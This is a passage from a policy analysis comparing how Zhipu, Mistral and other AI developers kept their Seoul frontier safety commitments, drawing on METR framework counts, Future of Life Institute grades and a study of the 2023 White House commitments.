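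Outside testers also choose which models to test. The UK study did not include Qwen, and CAISI's did not include GLM. Independent researchers can test Alibaba's closed models only through its service, where filters may affect the results and Alibaba can change the model. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had fulfilled their commitments. The public has since learned more about Zhipu's models, but from studies that Zhipu did not produce.

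## How signatories outside China compare

Like Zhipu, five companies outside China signed in Seoul but had not published a safety framework for severe risks by December 2025. One of them, Mistral, has disclosed less than Zhipu about the frontier risks of its flagship model. The leading developers outside China disclose far more, but four of them have weakened their promises to stop.

### Who has published a safety framework

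In December 2025, METR counted 12 published frameworks among the 20 Seoul signatories, and none of the 12 came from a Chinese company. They came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Cohere, the South Korean company Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

METR listed six signatories that had published nothing: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, the American start-up Inflection AI, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR did not count either company among the 12.

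Twelve of the 17 signatories outside China had published a framework, compared with none of the three Chinese signatories. The difference is noticeable, but three companies are too few to prove much. If the eight companies without a framework had been chosen at random from the 20, all three Chinese signatories would have been among them about 5% of the time.

MiniMax and 01.AI also had less time than most, since they joined three days before the Paris summit. But Nvidia and Magic joined the same day, and both have published frameworks. An earlier version of METR's list of companies without a framework included Nvidia, so it evidently published its framework after signing. Joining late explains why MiniMax and 01.AI had no frameworks by the summit, but not why they still had none ten months later. They may have published frameworks since METR's count.

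Many of the other signatories also fell short at first. On 19 February 2025, nine days after the summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), an AI watchdog group, announced that most of the original sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the pledge.

Publishing a framework does not necessarily fulfil the pledge, because clause IV also requires a promise to halt development and deployment. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Cohere's had neither and deals mainly with harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. By this measure, fewer than a third of the signatories had published a policy containing the central promise of the Seoul commitments.

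### Grades and test results

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in its July 2026 Index, seven of which had signed in Seoul.

| Company | Seoul signatory | Overall score and grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- |
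| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- |
| xAI | Yes | 0.65 (F) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 (F) | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

The overall scores are a poor guide to whether a company kept a pledge, because they also cover subjects such as whistleblowing and military use. xAI scored below Zhipu overall, partly because of an F for current harms, but scored higher in both domains closest to the Seoul commitments.

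Risk assessment grades correlate more closely with whether a company has published a framework than with its nationality. All five companies with a published framework received at least a D-, and all four without one received an F. Three of those four are Chinese, and the fourth, Mistral, is French. Writing down which risks it will test for probably makes it easier for a company to report the results, though companies that already run such tests may also be more willing to publish a framework.

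The evidence sheets show the same division. The table below applies this reference's disclosure categories to what the Future of Life Institute recorded about each company's flagship model.

| Model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Testing tied to a release decision | Testing reported |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Testing tied to a release decision | Testing tied to a release decision |
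| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Testing tied to a release decision | Testing tied to a release decision |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Testing tied to a release decision | Testing tied to a release decision |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Testing reported | Testing reported |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | Nothing | Capability score only |
| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) | Nothing | Nothing |
| V4 preview (DeepSeek) | Nothing | Nothing |
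| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | Nothing | Nothing |

Anthropic, for example, had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Opus 4.7 for help with known weapons. It concluded that the model needed strong safeguards but had not reached the threshold for creating novel weapons. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark without safeguards would contribute substantially to biological or chemical attacks, and rated that version "high risk". It then judged that its safeguards lowered the risk enough for release. xAI published scores for Grok 4.1 but did not assign the model a risk level under its own framework.

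Even the best of these disclosures have gaps. The institute's reviewers noted that no company had run controlled trials with human users on the flagship models in the Index, and almost none had obtained an independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

### Mistral as a comparison for Zhipu

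Mistral is the closest match for Zhipu among the signatories. Both companies are smaller than the American leaders, release open-weight models, and signed in Seoul on the first day. They therefore had the same deadline, a summit in Mistral's home country. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute recorded that both had signed but neither had published a framework.

Mistral's record is weaker than Zhipu's in other respects. Zhipu at least published a cyber score for GLM-5 and answered the institute's survey, to which Mistral did not reply. The reviewers found Mistral the most dismissive of frontier risk among the nine companies, whereas Zhipu's leaders have publicly acknowledged extreme risks.

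Unlike Zhipu, Mistral has also signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for state-of-the-art evaluations of models that pose systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU currently applies its safety requirements to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Mistral's signature therefore leads to frontier-risk testing only for models above that threshold. The Code also does not replace the framework that Mistral promised in Seoul to publish.

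If Zhipu's missing framework is a breach, so is Mistral's. It is also hard to attribute Zhipu's silence to Chinese regulation or political culture alone, because Mistral, a French company under European law, has been just as silent. Mistral's silence doesn't excuse Zhipu's, since each company made its own promise.

### Disclosing tests and promising to stop

A company can publish excellent test results and still abandon its promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped theirs.

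Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough, but the reviewers say it replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. They say OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. They say only that Meta has backslid.

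These findings partly conflict with METR's, which a few months earlier had identified halting conditions in all four companies' frameworks. Some of the difference is due to timing, because METR examined version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while the reviewers criticise version 3.0, published in February 2026. The two findings on OpenAI are compatible, because a framework can contain both a halting condition and an exception to it.

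The institute is not neutral about pauses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". But the companies publish their frameworks, so readers can check the reviewers' claims. For example, METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, which readers can compare.

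The Seoul commitments allow a company to revise its approach, but not to exceed its own threshold because a competitor has done so. Such an exception is therefore hard to reconcile with clause IV, even if the company announces it. A company would clearly break the clause only if it used the exception to continue with a model whose risk it could not keep below its threshold.

Zhipu has no published thresholds to loosen, so the fact that it has not loosened any does not show that it has been more consistent than Anthropic. Anthropic did loosen its promise, but outsiders can at least see how.

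Chinese developers' limited disclosure may also make the American retreat easier to defend. A company whose restraint depends on its competitors taking similar precautions can point to competitors that have published no thresholds and few test results. The institute notes that recent calls for a pause from Anthropic and OpenAI depend on companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms that outsiders can verify. Verifying such an agreement would require Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to disclose much more than they do now.

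### The White House commitments of 2023

American companies had a mixed record on voluntary pledges before Seoul. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments, ten of which also signed the Seoul commitments.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company red-teamed its models and whether it reported their limitations. They used only material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. A company received a point only if its public documents showed that the answer was yes.

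The average score was 53.3%, and the range was wide:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 43.4% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which the researchers attribute to market incentives. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every risk named in the commitments, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Like Zhipu in its GLM-5 report, most American signatories in 2024 thus advertised capabilities and said much less about severe risks. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

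A company with a low score may have kept its promise without publishing evidence of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. The scores also exclude everything published since 2024.

The study's two scorers initially agreed on only 75.6% of their 480 judgements, and the researchers name ambiguity in the commitments as a main cause of the disagreements. One commitment, for example, was simply to protect children. Meta received the point for working with child protection organisations, but another scorer could reasonably have withheld it because, as the researchers note, encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

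The Chinese industry commitments contain many vague phrases, such as "appropriate" safety measures and "realistic" risk baselines. The Seoul commitments are also vague in places, but they clearly require signatories to publish a safety framework by a particular summit, so it is much easier to show that Zhipu and Mistral missed that deadline than to show that either was not transparent enough about a particular model.

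The White House commitments also include a definition that could settle the dispute over which models count as frontier AI. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best. For companies that joined in September 2023, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. If the Seoul commitments had used the September definition, Zhipu could not argue that a new flagship was exempt because it trailed the leading American models.

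Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show compliance, and suggest that companies report their progress after six months. CAICT's disclosure exercise came close to this, but the researchers also want the public to be able to verify the reports.

### Whether Chinese companies answer to different rules

The Future of Life Institute warns that Chinese and American companies are hard to compare fairly. In China, binding national rules have the most influence on companies. Voluntary standards are often requirements in practice because regulators refer to them, and companies may adapt to a draft rule before it takes effect. The institute suggests that this could partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary safety commitments. It says it is "not obvious" whether companies are more likely to follow their own pledges or draft rules, and it does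 not claim that Chinese companies ignore their pledges.

There is good reason not to read too much into Alibaba's and DeepSeek's silence on frontier risk. A company used to reporting to officials may see little need to publish the same kind of information.

A preference for binding rules might explain a decision not to sign a voluntary pledge, but it does not excuse Zhipu, which signed one that required it to publish a framework by a known date and then failed to do so. Companies from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates published frameworks, so a company did not have to be one of the American leaders to produce one.

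Law also influences what American companies publish. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. Anthropic published its policy voluntarily in September 2023, before these requirements, but some of the current gap between American and Chinese model documents probably reflects different legal requirements.
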